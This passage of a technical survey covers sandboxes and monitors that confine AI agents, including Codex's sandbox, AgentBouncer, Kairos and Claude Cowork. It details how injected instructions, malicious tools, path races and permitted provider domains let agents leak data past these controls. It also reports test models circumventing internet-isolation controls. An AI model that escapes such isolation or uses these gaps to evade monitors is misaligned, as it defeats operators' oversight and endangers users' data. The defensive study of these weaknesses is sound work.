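| Seccomp filter (Linux) | The number of the call and its raw argument values | Can't read a path, because the argument is only the path's address in memory |
| Landlock and other Linux security modules | The file or other object that the kernel has found, and the type of access | Rules concern objects, not the content of a message |
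| eBPF hook (Linux) | Whatever is available where an administrator attaches it, such as a process and the address it contacts | Covers only the operations that have a hook |
| Seatbelt (macOS) | File paths and network access, according to a profile | Covers only processes started under the profile |
| Restricted accounts and tokens (Windows) | The identity of a process, compared with a file's access list or a firewall rule | Needs a separate identity for the agent's commands |

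Products combine controls because a seccomp filter suits broad rules, such as "no network sockets", but a rule about one file needs a control that works with files, such as Landlock. A program can apply Landlock to itself and its child processes without administrator rights.

### The Codex sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs commands on the user's own computer. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it does so within file and network limits that the user sets, and presents the sandbox as a layer of defence on top of the model's training. By default, commands can read files almost anywhere, but they can write only in the folder where the user is working and cannot reach the internet (Wiesen, *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*). Every process that a command starts has the same limits.

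On macOS, Codex generates a Seatbelt profile. *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Seatbelt denies whatever the profile doesn't allow, so Codex blocks network access by leaving it out of the profile. If the user has set up a proxy to check connections, the profile allows traffic only to the proxy's ports on the same machine.

Codex has changed how it sandboxes commands on Linux. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, November 2025) found that Codex used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block network access. OpenAI now tells users in *Sandbox* to install bubblewrap, a program that starts a command with its own restricted view of the system. According to OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, which is based on a reading of the source code, bubblewrap first sets up the isolated environment, then Codex installs a seccomp filter inside it before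 the command runs.

Windows had no ready equivalent. Wiesen rejected three built-in options:

- AppContainer suits applications that know in advance what they need, whereas a coding agent may run almost any tool.
- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, but Codex has to work on the user's real files.
- Integrity levels would have required marking the user's folder as low-trust, which would have let every low-trust program write there.

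The team instead created a security identity for the sandbox alone. Commands run with a restricted version of the token, the object Windows uses to identify a process. A write succeeds only if both the account running the command and the sandbox identity have permission. This lets Codex write in a project folder but not in the subfolders that hold the project's version history and the agent's settings.

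Network access was harder to block. The first version set environment variables that sent programs to a proxy that didn't exist. Many tools obey such settings, but a program can ignore them and open its own socket, so Wiesen calls the protection "advisory". Windows Firewall couldn't single out the sandbox identity while commands ran under the user's own account. Codex now runs commands under one of two extra local accounts, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. Creating the accounts requires administrator rights once, at setup. Vaughan (2026) points out in *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* that the sandbox accounts also can't use the credentials Windows protects, even when they have network access, because Windows ties those credentials to the developer's profile.

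When a command needs more access than the sandbox allows, Codex asks the user, unless the user has turned off these prompts. The user can also add writable folders or write rules that let commands with a given prefix run outside the sandbox. Such a rule removes the operating system's limits from those commands, so it should be narrow. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy for the company's own staff. The policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

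Other products respond differently when a sandbox can't be enforced. In the GitHub Copilot app, a sandboxed command fails with an error if the operating system can't enforce the requested limits (GitHub, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox on native Windows. Both sandboxes are off by default, so a company can't assume that an installed agent uses one.

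In the sales office, Codex's default limits would let a command read the customer list but stop it from uploading the list. An operator could also make the file unreadable, but the agent needs to read it for the weekly report, and fixed limits can't allow reading for one purpose and forbid it for another.

### When the checker is outside the kernel

A more flexible method, system-call interposition, pauses each call and lets a separate program decide, with more information than the kernel has. In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel (2003) describes what went wrong while he and his colleagues built Janus, a sandbox of this kind. In Janus, a small kernel module paused sensitive calls, and an ordinary program read the policy and decided whether to allow each one.

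One lasting problem is that the checker's record of the system's state can be wrong. Under one policy, a web server could listen for connections with one network protocol but not another. Janus recorded each socket's protocol when the server created it. But a program can make an existing socket number refer to a different socket, and Janus didn't track one way of doing this. Its record then no longer matched the kernel's, and it could approve calls that the policy forbade. Experienced Unix programmers had written this code, and nobody noticed the error until a rewrite several years later.

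File names caused similar problems. The same path can lead to different files for different processes, and any part of it may be a symbolic link, which redirects to another location. Janus at first worked out the destination itself and sometimes got it wrong. In both cases, Garfinkel concluded that the checker should get this information from the kernel instead of keeping its own copy of the kernel's state or repeating its calculations.

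The other lasting problem is that the arguments can change after the check. The kernel copies plain numbers as soon as a call begins, but it reads a path from the program's memory only just before using it. If another thread changes the path in between, the kernel opens a different file from the one the checker approved. Redirecting a link or renaming a folder at that moment can have the same result. This resembles the delay between looking at a screen and clicking, except that here the program being checked can cause the change itself.

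In *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), Watson demonstrated attacks of this type against three working systems, GSWTK, Systrace and CerbNG. Such attacks can let a program gain privileges or escape the audit log.

Janus handled changing arguments by first copying them into kernel memory, so that the check and the call used the same copy. Links were harder to handle, and Garfinkel finds a gap in each of three successive rules for restricting them. Janus also didn't support multithreaded programs, a limitation that would exclude every major browser today.

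Controls inside the kernel avoid most of these problems. A seccomp filter checks only values that the kernel has already copied, which is also why it can't read paths. Linux security modules act after the kernel has followed the path, so they check the file that the program will get. Windows likewise compares a process's token with the access list of the object it is opening. These controls don't need to keep their own copy of the system's state, but their rules must be simple enough for the kernel to evaluate on every access.

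Even a correct refusal can do harm. Some programs start with administrator rights and then make a system call to give them up. Garfinkel found several that didn't check whether the call had worked, so a gate that refused it would leave them running with more rights than intended. He recommends allowing calls that reduce a program's rights, or stopping the program altogether.

### AgentBouncer

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) returns to interposition, with a language model as the checker, to protect coding agents. In its main example, an attacker supplies a tool that checks a patch, as advertised, but also silently deletes a system file containing group passwords. The agent's request and the tool's output both look normal, so a gate on tool calls would miss the attack, but the deletion requires a system call.

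AgentBouncer handles each call as follows:

1. A seccomp filter makes the kernel pause calls that concern files, programs, processes or the network, and pass them to AgentBouncer.
2. AgentBouncer reduces each call to an operation, a resource and, for files, whether the access is a read or a write.
3. It looks for an earlier decision on the same request in the current run.
4. If there is none, it consults a preset profile of 60 rules, which allow routine accesses such as running system programs or reading shared libraries.
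5. If no rule applies, it checks whether the model has already approved a whole folder or group of web addresses that includes the resource.
6. Otherwise it asks the model, called the arbiter, and stores the answer for the rest of the run.

A refused call returns a permission error, and the rest of the tool can continue. AgentBouncer also tells the agent what the arbiter refused.

The arbiter receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason and the request, but not tool output. It assesses whether the access is necessary and safe. It refuses anything unsafe, and the less necessary an access seems, the more certain the arbiter must be that it is safe. For example, adding a line to the shell's start-up file is reasonable if the user asked to change the shell's settings, but the arbiter should refuse it if the task is to update a project's documentation.

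At the system-call level, installing a software package and sending a secret to an attacker can both appear as a connection to port 443. AgentBouncer therefore blocks all connections except those within the same environment and those to its own proxy. The proxy decrypts web traffic and gives the arbiter the full URL and body of each request. For other traffic, the arbiter gets only the host and port.

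### What AgentBouncer stopped

Joos and Pradel combined 85 attack goals with real software-repair tasks. They created 340 attacks by delivering each goal in four ways: through an injected instruction, a malicious tool, a planted script and a poisoned repository. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the agent and the arbiter. The table compares AgentBouncer with some of the other defences they tested.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without an attack | Harmless tool calls that the defence made fail |
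|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% | None |
| Fixed rules on tool calls (AgentSpec) | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| Tool calls compared with a plan (Drift) | 83.53% | 67.06% | 1.04% |
| Safety classifier on each tool call (Llama Guard) | 11.47% | 1.18% | 71.57% |
| Events judged after they happen (AgentSentinel) | 33.82% | 76.47% | 2.48% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |
| AgentBouncer without the arbiter | 0% | 8.24% | 13.91% |

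Llama Guard blocked nearly as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but only because it refused most of the agent's work. AgentSentinel also watches what happens on the machine, but it kills the process afterwards, and in 24 attacks the full damage had already occurred by then. Small differences in the share of tasks solved are probably noise, since there were only 85 tasks.

The last row shows why AgentBouncer needs a model. With only the preset profile, no attack succeeded, but the agent couldn't edit the project's files. Adding the arbiter made the agent useful again but also let 36 attacks through. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as both agent and arbiter, 7.65 percent of attacks succeeded.

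An average task without an attack produced 28,167 decisions about operating-system calls. Joos and Pradel calculate that sending them all to the model would have taken about 25.5 hours and cost 13 dollars per task. Instead, the preset profile handled 96.69 percent and stored answers handled nearly all the rest, leaving an average of 7.8 for the arbiter. AgentBouncer increased the average task time from 60 to 108 seconds and the cost by 0.0036 dollars, or 38 percent. The delay is acceptable for an agent working in the background but would annoy someone waiting for each step.

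The stored answers can become outdated, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted remembered approvals. A script that the arbiter has approved may have different contents the next time it runs. The changed script would still need new calls to do damage, and those go through AgentBouncer too. Stored approvals accounted for 2 of the 36 successful attacks. In one, the arbiter had approved a whole system folder after a harmless read.

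The arbiter takes 3.3 seconds per decision, which also gives Watson's type of attack plenty of time to change a path. The kernel rereads the path from the program's memory if it then carries out the original call, but not if the checker opens the file itself and hands over the result. Anyone who adopts a design like this should find out which method it uses and test it with a multithreaded program.

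A failure rate of about one in ten is too high for a system's only check. The attacks also came from a fixed set, so an attacker who studied the arbiter might succeed more often. Joos and Pradel say that AgentBouncer offers no formal guarantee and recommend combining it with narrow permissions and other safeguards.

### Bytes and paths without a purpose

Most of the 36 successful attacks consisted of steps that weren't clearly harmful on their own, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. The first limit of any gate at this level is that a system call specifies a file and the type of access, but not the reason for it. The sales agent opens the customer list with the same call whether it is writing the weekly report or preparing an attachment for a stranger.

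The content of a call can also be unavailable to the checker. AgentBouncer's arbiter detects a program's attempt to write to the shell's start-up file but not the data to be written, and 5 of 20 attacks on that file succeeded. Outgoing messages are usually encrypted before they reach the kernel, so a gate there cannot read them.

AgentBouncer recovers some of the purpose from the user's task and the agent's stated reason. In one attack, a script read a configuration file and sent it to an outside server. The arbiter allowed the read in three of the four versions and refused the transmission in all four, because the proxy revealed its destination and content. The customer list should be handled the same way, with the read allowed and the transmission refused. But the task and the stated reason can also mislead the arbiter. Attacks succeeded in 14.12 percent of cases when the attacker added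 a justification to the task, and in 7.06 percent when the attack was hidden in a tool or repository.

An operator can also avoid the question of purpose by splitting the work between two processes. One reads the customer list and has no network access, while the other uses the network and can't open the list. The kernel can enforce both limits exactly. Garfinkel warns that two such processes can leak data together if they share memory or can pass open files to each other. The operator has to close those connections too, and still needs a checked channel for sending out the weekly report.

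### Acts performed by other programs

The second limit is that other programs make some of the calls for the agent. The employee's browser and mail program are usually already running when the agent's commands start, so a sandbox around those commands doesn't cover them. When the agent clicks "Send", the mail program uses its own permissions to open the attachment and contact the server, and a filter on the agent's process receives neither call.

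Garfinkel found the same problem in Janus with system services, which he called "unhelpful processes". His example is a service that looks up user accounts for other programs through a local socket. A sandboxed program with access to that socket could get information from files it wasn't allowed to open.

Agents add more helpers of this kind, such as Claude Code's local tool servers and hooks, which run with the user's full access. AgentBouncer permits every connection within the same environment, on the grounds that such a connection can't carry data out. That is reasonable in the isolated container that Joos and Pradel used. On an employee's computer, however, a local service may forward what it receives to the internet, and the rule would then let data out.

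Operators can narrow the gap by starting helper programs inside the sandbox, and Bolin includes an example of this with a tool server. Codex's network settings also let operators restrict which local sockets the agent's commands may use. Another option is to put a rule on the other program, for instance by forbidding the mail program and the browser to open the customer list. That would stop attachments through both desktop mail and webmail, whether the agent or the employee clicked. But it would also stop the employee from mailing the list to a colleague, and it would fail if the agent first copied the list into a file that the rule doesn't cover.

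Each of these remedies requires the operator to know which programs can act for the agent. On an ordinary desktop, that list is long and changes whenever someone installs software. The operator can instead move the agent and all its helpers into a separate machine and control what leaves it.

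## Putting one gate around the whole machine

The separate machine is usually a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own kernel, files and programs. The host, the real computer it runs on, controls which folders appear inside the VM and where its network traffic goes. If the agent, desktop, browser and shell all run in the VM, so does the mail program that sends a message when the agent clicks. A gate at the edge of the VM receives that message, but a sandbox around only the agent's own commands would miss it. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), starting the whole agent in one sandbox avoids most of the gaps that remain when each tool has its own sandbox.

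Vendors already offer isolated desktops. OpenAI gives developers instructions for a Linux desktop with Firefox that can't reach any outside site. For tasks that need the internet, it recommends a VM, or another environment whose network rules allow only the necessary sites. Microsoft offers Cloud PCs for agents, which it assigns from a shared pool and resets after every session.

### The four routes at the boundary

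Suppose the company gives the sales agent a VM with a browser, a mail program and a shared folder that holds the customer list. The agent's clicks and keystrokes then affect only the VM until a program writes to the shared folder or uses the network.

| Route | What happens inside the VM | What crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop mail window | The mail program attaches the list and sends the message | A file read, then a connection to the mail server, perhaps in a mail protocol |
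| Webmail through browser control | The page's script uploads the attachment and later sends the message | A file read, then several web requests to the webmail site |
| Mail service's API | A tool server or script builds the call | A file read, then a web request with the recipient, text and attachment |
| Command | A new process opens the list and contacts a server | A file read, then traffic to whatever host the command names |

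All four routes start with the same file read and end with network traffic, so the operator no longer needs a complete list of tools. But everything that can act for the agent has to be inside the VM. If the agent controlled a mail program on the employee's own desktop, the message would leave from there and bypass the gate.

### How Kairos confines an agent

*Kairos* (October 2026) works out this design in detail for coding agents. It runs an unmodified agent in a small VM that has three channels to the outside:

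- The file channel shares the user's working folder. The agent's changes go into a separate layer on the host, so the real folder stays as it was until the monitor applies them.
- The network channel sends all outgoing traffic to a proxy on the host. The proxy can decrypt web traffic because the VM accepts its certificate.
- The control channel is the terminal through which the task arrives and the answer returns.

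The monitor doesn't check temporary files or anything else that stays inside the VM. It records each crossing as an event

*e* = (*ch*, *dir*, *op*, *obj*, *v*)

where *ch* is the channel, *dir* the direction, *op* the operation, *obj* the file or destination and *v* the content. No field identifies the click, tool or script that caused the event, so the same rule applies to all of them.

The design guarantees that every effect leaving the VM goes through the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold even if the agent is completely hostile, but they assume that the VM has no other channels, that the host and monitor work correctly, and that the company running the model doesn't collude with the attacker. The last assumption is necessary because a frontier model usually runs on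 its provider's servers, so the monitor has to allow traffic between the agent and the provider. The guarantees don't cover escapes from the VM, covert channels or harm done by the text of the agent's answer.

### Release, refuse or defer

A gate that can only allow or refuse an action must decide before it has much evidence. In the paper's example, an agent sets up a code repository by following a guide from the web. One step in the guide is to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone commits a change. Refusing the hook would break many legitimate setups, but allowing it might plant a malicious program, and whether it is malicious becomes clear only when it runs.

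*Kairos* therefore has a third answer, defer, which postpones the decision until the effect would become irreversible. How it does this depends on the effect:

- It stages a file change, so the agent sees the new version while the real folder keeps the old one.
- It holds a request that changes something on a server and gives the agent a stand-in reply.
- It can't hold a request that fetches content, because the agent needs the actual reply, so this kind gets a decision before it leaves.

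Meanwhile, the agent continues working on the provisional state. If the monitor decides to release the work, it applies the staged changes and sends the held requests. Otherwise it discards them and notifies the agent, whose context may still contain a reply to a request that was never sent. In the example, the agent's next commit runs the hook, which tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks that request, and the monitor then discards the hook as well because of the attempt.

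Deferral would probably help less on the webmail route. A webmail site normally answers an upload with an identifier that the page needs to send the message, and a stand-in reply wouldn't contain a valid one. The prototype also keeps only one group of provisional effects open at a time and must settle it before the next request that changes something. Webmail sends such requests often, so the monitor would have to make many of its decisions almost immediately.

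### Labels for sources and data

The operator writes a short policy that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the parties that may receive it. From this the monitor gives values two labels. Integrity is either trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality runs from public to critical. A combination of values gets the lower integrity and the higher confidentiality of its parts. For each effect, the monitor then asks three questions in order:

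1. Does an explicit rule forbid the effect? If so, the monitor refuses it.
2. Do the values that steer the effect, such as a recipient, a destination or a command, come from a trusted source? The body of an email may contain untrusted text, but the address may not be untrusted.
3. May the destination receive the data?

The second and third questions can be written as

every *x* in *G*(*e*) matches a value in *T*, and ℓ(*e*) ≤ *clr*(*obj*)

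where *G*(*e*) is the set of steering values, *T* the set of values received so far from trusted sources, ℓ(*e*) the highest sensitivity found in the effect and *clr*(*obj*) the highest sensitivity its destination may receive. The monitor releases the effect if both conditions hold and defers it otherwise. Two values match if they are identical apart from capital letters and spaces.

Suppose the company trusts the employee's task, marks the customer list as sensitive and lets the mail server receive it, because staff mail the list to each other. If a stranger emails to ask for the list, the stranger's address matches nothing in *T*, so the monitor defers the outgoing message. But if the employee's task names an outside partner, the monitor treats the partner's address as trusted and releases the message, even if the company forbids sending the list outside. To block that message, the company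 would need to give the monitor an explicit rule against outside recipients, and the monitor would have to find the recipient in every format that a mail program or website uses.

The synchronised folder from the first section also needs an explicit rule. The file channel receives writes to that folder, which a gate on network traffic alone would miss. But *Kairos* lets the working folder hold data of any sensitivity, on the grounds that data written there doesn't leave. That isn't true of the synchronised folder, which another program copies to a partner every night, so the operator should forbid writes to it or keep it out of the VM.

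### The model that decides deferred cases

A language model decides the deferred cases, though a person or another policy program could do it instead. The model has no tools. It receives the task, the policy, the trace of events, the origin of each value and the untrusted content involved. It can release or refuse only what the policy has deferred, so it can't overturn a refusal. If the call fails or the monitor can't parse the answer, the effect counts as refused.

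Because this model reads untrusted text, an attacker can try to manipulate it. Li and colleagues raise the same problem for any model used as a monitor. In *Kairos*, an attacker who manipulates the model can cause only effects that no rule forbids, so the company should write its firmest rules as explicit refusals. The *Kairos* tests left out such rules because a rule written for a known attack would block it by construction.

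### What the tests measured

The main test used AgentDojo, with 97 tasks and 629 injection cases. GPT-4.1 was both the agent and the model that decided deferred cases.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 43.8 |
| Progent, a policy on tool calls | 11.5% | 78.2% | 69.2 |
| CaMeL, a program fixed in advance | 0.2% | 38.0% | 37.9 |
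| *Kairos* | 2.7% | 85.1% | 82.8 |

The score multiplies the share of tasks completed by the share of attacks that failed. For *Kairos* this is 85.1 × (1 − 0.027) = 82.8. The score gives no extra weight to security, so a defence that completed every task but let 17 percent of attacks through would score slightly higher, at 83.0. A company mainly worried about its customer list might therefore prefer CaMeL for its lower attack rate, even though the agent completes less than half as many tasks. The small gain in completed tasks that *Kairos* shows over the undefended agent is probably noise, because the researchers ran each configuration once.

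They also tested a strict version that refuses everything the policy would defer. Attack success didn't measurably change, but the agent completed only 42.7 percent of its tasks in runs without attacks. The written policy therefore provides nearly all the measured security, and the model that decides deferred cases restores the agent's usefulness. In the runs without attacks, the policy released 83 percent of effects by itself, and the model refused only one of the rest.

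Results were worse on longer tasks. AgentDyn has 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent works out what to do as it goes. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded 1.7 percent of the time, compared with a published 37.8 percent without a defence. The agent completed 51.7 percent of tasks without an attack, close to the undefended 53.3 percent, but only 37.1 percent under attack, compared with 55.5 percent undefended. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90 percent of their performance, while those that continued past two or more kept 62 percent.

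In AutoDojo, an attacker rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. With the defence in place, 8.8 percent of these attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded, compared with 52.4 percent without any defence and 7.7 percent with Progent. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, because the deciding model then treated the document's instructions as the user's own. The attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked, so one who knew the policy and the deciding model could probably succeed more often.

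The monitor itself added little delay on the real VM, at 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per permitted request. These times don't include the deciding model, which raised token use by 17.7 percent in ordinary runs and 33.6 percent under attack.

The attack results come from a different setup, in which the benchmarks simulated their tools in memory and nothing crossed a VM boundary. An adapter turned each simulated tool call into an event that still contained the tool's name and arguments, and the policy specified which argument was the destination. A deployed monitor would have to recover this information from file operations and web requests, so it might defer more effects or recognise fewer of them. None of the tests used a graphical desktop either.

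Most of the models were also old, and newer ones follow injections much less often even without a monitor, so the fall from 47.0 to 2.7 percent probably overstates how much the design would help a current frontier agent. The three confinement guarantees are the stronger reason to use the design because they don't depend on the model.

### What the boundary cannot settle

A gate on tools can attach a rule to an operation and to the role of each argument, such as "the recipient of a message". A gate at the boundary has only a path or destination and some content to work with, so its policy can express fewer rules. It shares this problem with a gate on system calls, although decryption makes the problem less severe for web traffic.

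Decryption has limits too. Programs that accept only their own server's certificate won't work through the proxy, and files encrypted before sending stay unreadable. Mail programs also encode attachments, so a monitor must decode them before it can search for customers' names.

The two labels also fail differently. If the monitor doesn't recognise a trusted value, it defers the effect, which causes a delay, but if it doesn't recognise sensitive data, it treats the data as public and may release it. *Kairos* finds sensitive data by matching text, so it would miss a paraphrase or translation of the list. A file's sensitivity label is also lost if the agent moves the data to another file before reading it. The paper assumes that an agent under a stranger's influence doesn't deliberately disguise values. If the agent does disguise them, its traffic still has to pass through the monitor, but the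 labels no longer reliably identify what the traffic contains. The monitor could instead label everything the agent sends according to everything the agent has read, but it would then defer nearly every effect after the agent read its first untrusted page.

An agent can expose sensitive data without sending it across the boundary. If a copy of the customer list is already in the company's cloud storage and the agent's browser is logged in there, a short request can make the storage service share the file with an outside address. The monitor can check the address, but the request contains no customer names to detect, and the monitor can't control what the service does afterwards. The VM limits what the agent can reach on the employee's computer, but what the agent can do elsewhere depends on the accounts logged in inside the VM.

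### Claude Cowork

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes how this approach worked in Claude Cowork, a commercial agent for office work. The first version, including the agent loop, ran entirely in a VM on the user's computer. The VM had access to a folder chosen by the user and a settings folder, while the user's credentials stayed on the host. No program outside the VM could exempt a command from the VM's limits. In Claude Code, by contrast, a process outside the sandbox determines whether each command runs inside it.

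Anthropic later moved the agent loop out of the VM and onto the host, because a failed VM start had made the whole product unusable. On the host, the loop could still help the user fix the error. Anthropic also moved local tool servers to the host, partly because some have to work with other programs there, such as databases. Anthropic says that moving the loop had little effect on security because the VM still confined the code that the agent ran. But some of the agent's actions no longer passed through the VM, and administrators had to decide separately which local tool servers to allow.

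The isolation also failed to prevent a leak reported by an outside party, in which hidden instructions in a file could make Cowork upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because Cowork must contact Anthropic's servers to function. Anthropic concluded that permission to contact a domain is permission to use every function available there. It added a proxy that inspects traffic to its own service and accepts only requests with the session token issued to that VM.

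This case also weakens one of the assumptions in *Kairos*. The attacker needed only an ordinary account with the model provider, not the provider's collusion. Since the prototype releases all traffic to the provider, it would probably have released this upload too. Anyone who deploys such a monitor should check which account that traffic uses.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code plausible instructions that included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the user had typed the request, defences in the model had little to detect, and an integrity label would have marked the address as trusted. Limits on which files the agent could read and which network destinations it could reach would have stopped the leak, and a label on the credentials might have too.

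Cowork has changed again since then. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, new sessions run by default in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. The agent loop is back inside the boundary, and all traffic from the sandbox goes through a proxy that the agent can't reconfigure. However, several of the agent's abilities run outside the sandbox. Anthropic's servers make the calls to connectors such as Gmail, which keeps the credentials out of the sandbox. According to Anthropic's documentation, the list of permitted destinations also doesn't apply to web searches that run at the model provider. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* adds that browser use and screen control work through the desktop app on the user's computer. For screen control, Anthropic warns that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications".

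Of the four routes for the customer list, only the command would therefore go through the sandbox's proxy. The API route would start from Anthropic's servers, and the webmail and mail-window routes from the employee's computer. Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans don't include screen control, so many companies couldn't use the mail-window route. Operators of any such product should ask where each ability runs before relying on the boundary. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* likewise tells developers to set network rules according to where each tool connection runs.

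The security software that companies use to monitor employees' computers also can't see inside a VM. Customers asked Anthropic why their security software could not inspect Cowork's VM. Administrators can export event logs, but Anthropic acknowledges that reading logs afterwards is not the same as live monitoring.

### One boundary or several layers

The main argument for one boundary is that it leaves fewer routes to miss, because it depends only on a short list of exits that one team can examine. It also needs no cooperation from the agent, so it works for closed products whose harness the company can't modify.

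The argument for layers is that a single gate can have a fault. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for cyber capabilities circumvented the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI concluded that no one should assume any single control is fully robust. It now requires VM sandboxes for high-risk code, with network limits at the sandbox and independent limits in the surrounding infrastructure. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxed code can still reach, so that the code can't use them to get around the boundary. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six government agencies, similarly recommends overlapping controls wherever information enters or leaves the system.

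Anthropic's experience suggests that custom code is the part of a boundary most likely to fail. The proxy Anthropic wrote itself failed, while widely used components, such as the software that runs the VM, held up. A monitor that interprets mail formats and tracks labels is also custom code, and it requires much more of it than a simple list of destinations does.

Layers help only if they are on the same route and fail for different reasons. If the boundary misses 2 percent of forbidden messages, a gate at the mail service misses 5 percent, and their errors are independent, only 0.1 percent get past both. But if both use the same model to judge the same text, one persuasive email may get past both. Gates on four separate channels don't add layers, because each route passes through only one of them. Layers also add false alarms. If the two gates wrongly refuse 2 and 5 percent of legitimate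 messages, together they refuse about 7 percent.

Inner gates also have information that the boundary lacks, and *Kairos* describes gates on tools as complementary to its own. But an agent can reach a gate inside the VM, and a hostile agent might alter the gate's reports. The boundary can safely refuse a message because of such a gate's warning, but it shouldn't release one just because a program inside the VM has approved it.

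The two designs work best together if the boundary forces the agent to use a gate that can interpret the message. The sales office could give the VM no mail credentials and block all outside connections except those to a credential broker for the mail service. Attempts to send the list through webmail, the desktop mail program or a stranger's server would then fail, and the boundary wouldn't need to interpret them. The agent could no longer use the mail window, and the company would depend heavily on the broker's rule being right. A second rule at the mail service, blocking the customer list from going to outside addresses, would catch some of the broker's mistakes, provided the two rules use different code to recognise the list.

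## Writing one policy for actions from every channel

A credential broker behind a sealed boundary protects the customer list, but the agent can no longer use the mail window or webmail. A company that wants to keep all four channels needs the other design from the first section, in which each channel has its own gate and every gate sends actions to the same decision point. One rule can cover all four channels only if clicks, page actions, API calls and commands reach the decision point in the same form, so the normaliser translates them into that form.

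### A common description of an effect

Zhu and Wang describe every effect with ten fields. The table fills them in for one forbidden message, which sends the customer list to an outside partner. The last two columns show where the normaliser could find each value if the agent clicks "Send" in the mail window or calls the mail service's API.

| Field | Value for this message | Source for a click | Source for an API call |
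|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | The sales agent, acting for the employee | The logged-in session | The account behind the access token |
| Operation | Send a message | The handler behind the button | The endpoint of the call |
| Resource | The customer list | The attachment in the mail window | The attachment field |
| Recipient | The partner's full address | The recipient box | The recipient field |
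| Fields | Subject and text | The rest of the form | The rest of the call |
| Quantity | One message | One click | One call |
| Purpose | Answering the partner | The user's task | The user's task |
| Data class | Confidential | The file's label | The file's label |
| State key | The draft whose current version matters | The open draft | The draft's identifier |
| Sink | The company's mail server | Fixed in advance for this button | Fixed in advance for this endpoint |

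Both translations should produce the same ten values and therefore the same decision. The company can then write its rule once: refuse any send operation if the data is confidential and the recipient is outside the company. The rule doesn't refer to buttons or endpoints, so it will also apply to a new mail program once somebody writes a normaliser for that program.

Zhu and Wang require a value in every field, even if it is an explicit "none". An action may arrive in pieces, as typed text does, so a normaliser can either return a complete effect, wait for more input or reject the action.

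Neither the click nor the call contains the purpose or the data class. The purpose has to come from the user's task, and the data class from a label that somebody has put on the file, so one missing label can defeat the rule on every channel. Zhu and Wang's implementation starts from events that already contain all ten fields. A click in their tests is a known button handler with a completed form, so the tests don't show how to get from a pair of coordinates to that form.

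### Where the translation goes wrong

Requests often leave out details that the application fills in. A mail window may copy every message to a shared mailbox, and a file-sharing API may make a new link public unless the caller says otherwise. Two actions with the same name can therefore have different effects. Zhu and Wang require the normaliser to fill in these defaults before the decision, and they treat two actions as equivalent only if both would cause the same change at the sink.

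Aliases cause errors too. An internal address such as "partners" may be a mailing list with outside members, and a harmless-looking file name may be a link to the customer list. The normaliser has to resolve each name exactly as the mail server or file system will. Liu found the same problem with tool arguments.

Free-form shell text is the hardest case because a single line can contain variables and loops or start another program, and its effect may depend on files that change before it runs. Zhu and Wang don't try to interpret such text, and advise operators either to offer the agent a limited set of typed operations or to leave the shell outside the guarantee. If the sales agent keeps a general shell, the company still needs a gate on system calls or around the machine.

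When the normaliser can't determine what an action will do, it must reject the action. If it guessed, the decision point might approve an effect it never evaluated, and an agent under a stranger's influence could choose the least clear form to exploit this. After a rejection, the agent usually only has to try again in a clearer form.

A correct decision can also lose its meaning on the way to the sink. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The policy records both the content and the recipient, but the system then issues a credential that simply permits sending mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would still deliver the message to Bob. To rule this out, the controls must satisfy

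α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

where *P* is the approved policy, *M*(*P*) the credentials and rules that implement it, and *E* the effects that these controls allow. The function α translates those effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. The controls may allow less than the policy does, but never more.

Zhou and Zhang suggest that each tool should have an effect contract, a list of everything it can read, send or change. The gate blocks permitted work if the contract lists too much, and may miss a violation if the contract omits an effect. The contract becomes outdated if the tool starts forwarding data to another service, even though the tool's name and arguments stay the same.

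Language models can help describe tools, but they make mistakes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 label 100 unfamiliar tools with action types such as "send" and "delete". Its labels matched human annotators' labels exactly for 69.0 percent of the tools, and by a more lenient measure for 90.0 percent. The set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so accuracy on ordinary ones is probably higher. But the model and the annotators read only each tool's name, description and input format, so a false description could have misled both.

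### CSAgent

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CSAgent, which checks commands, API calls and clicks against policies written in one format. CSAgent treats each action as a function call, such as "send email" or "delete file". Developers write the policies in advance, by hand or with a language model's help, and CSAgent looks them up by function and then by the user's intent.

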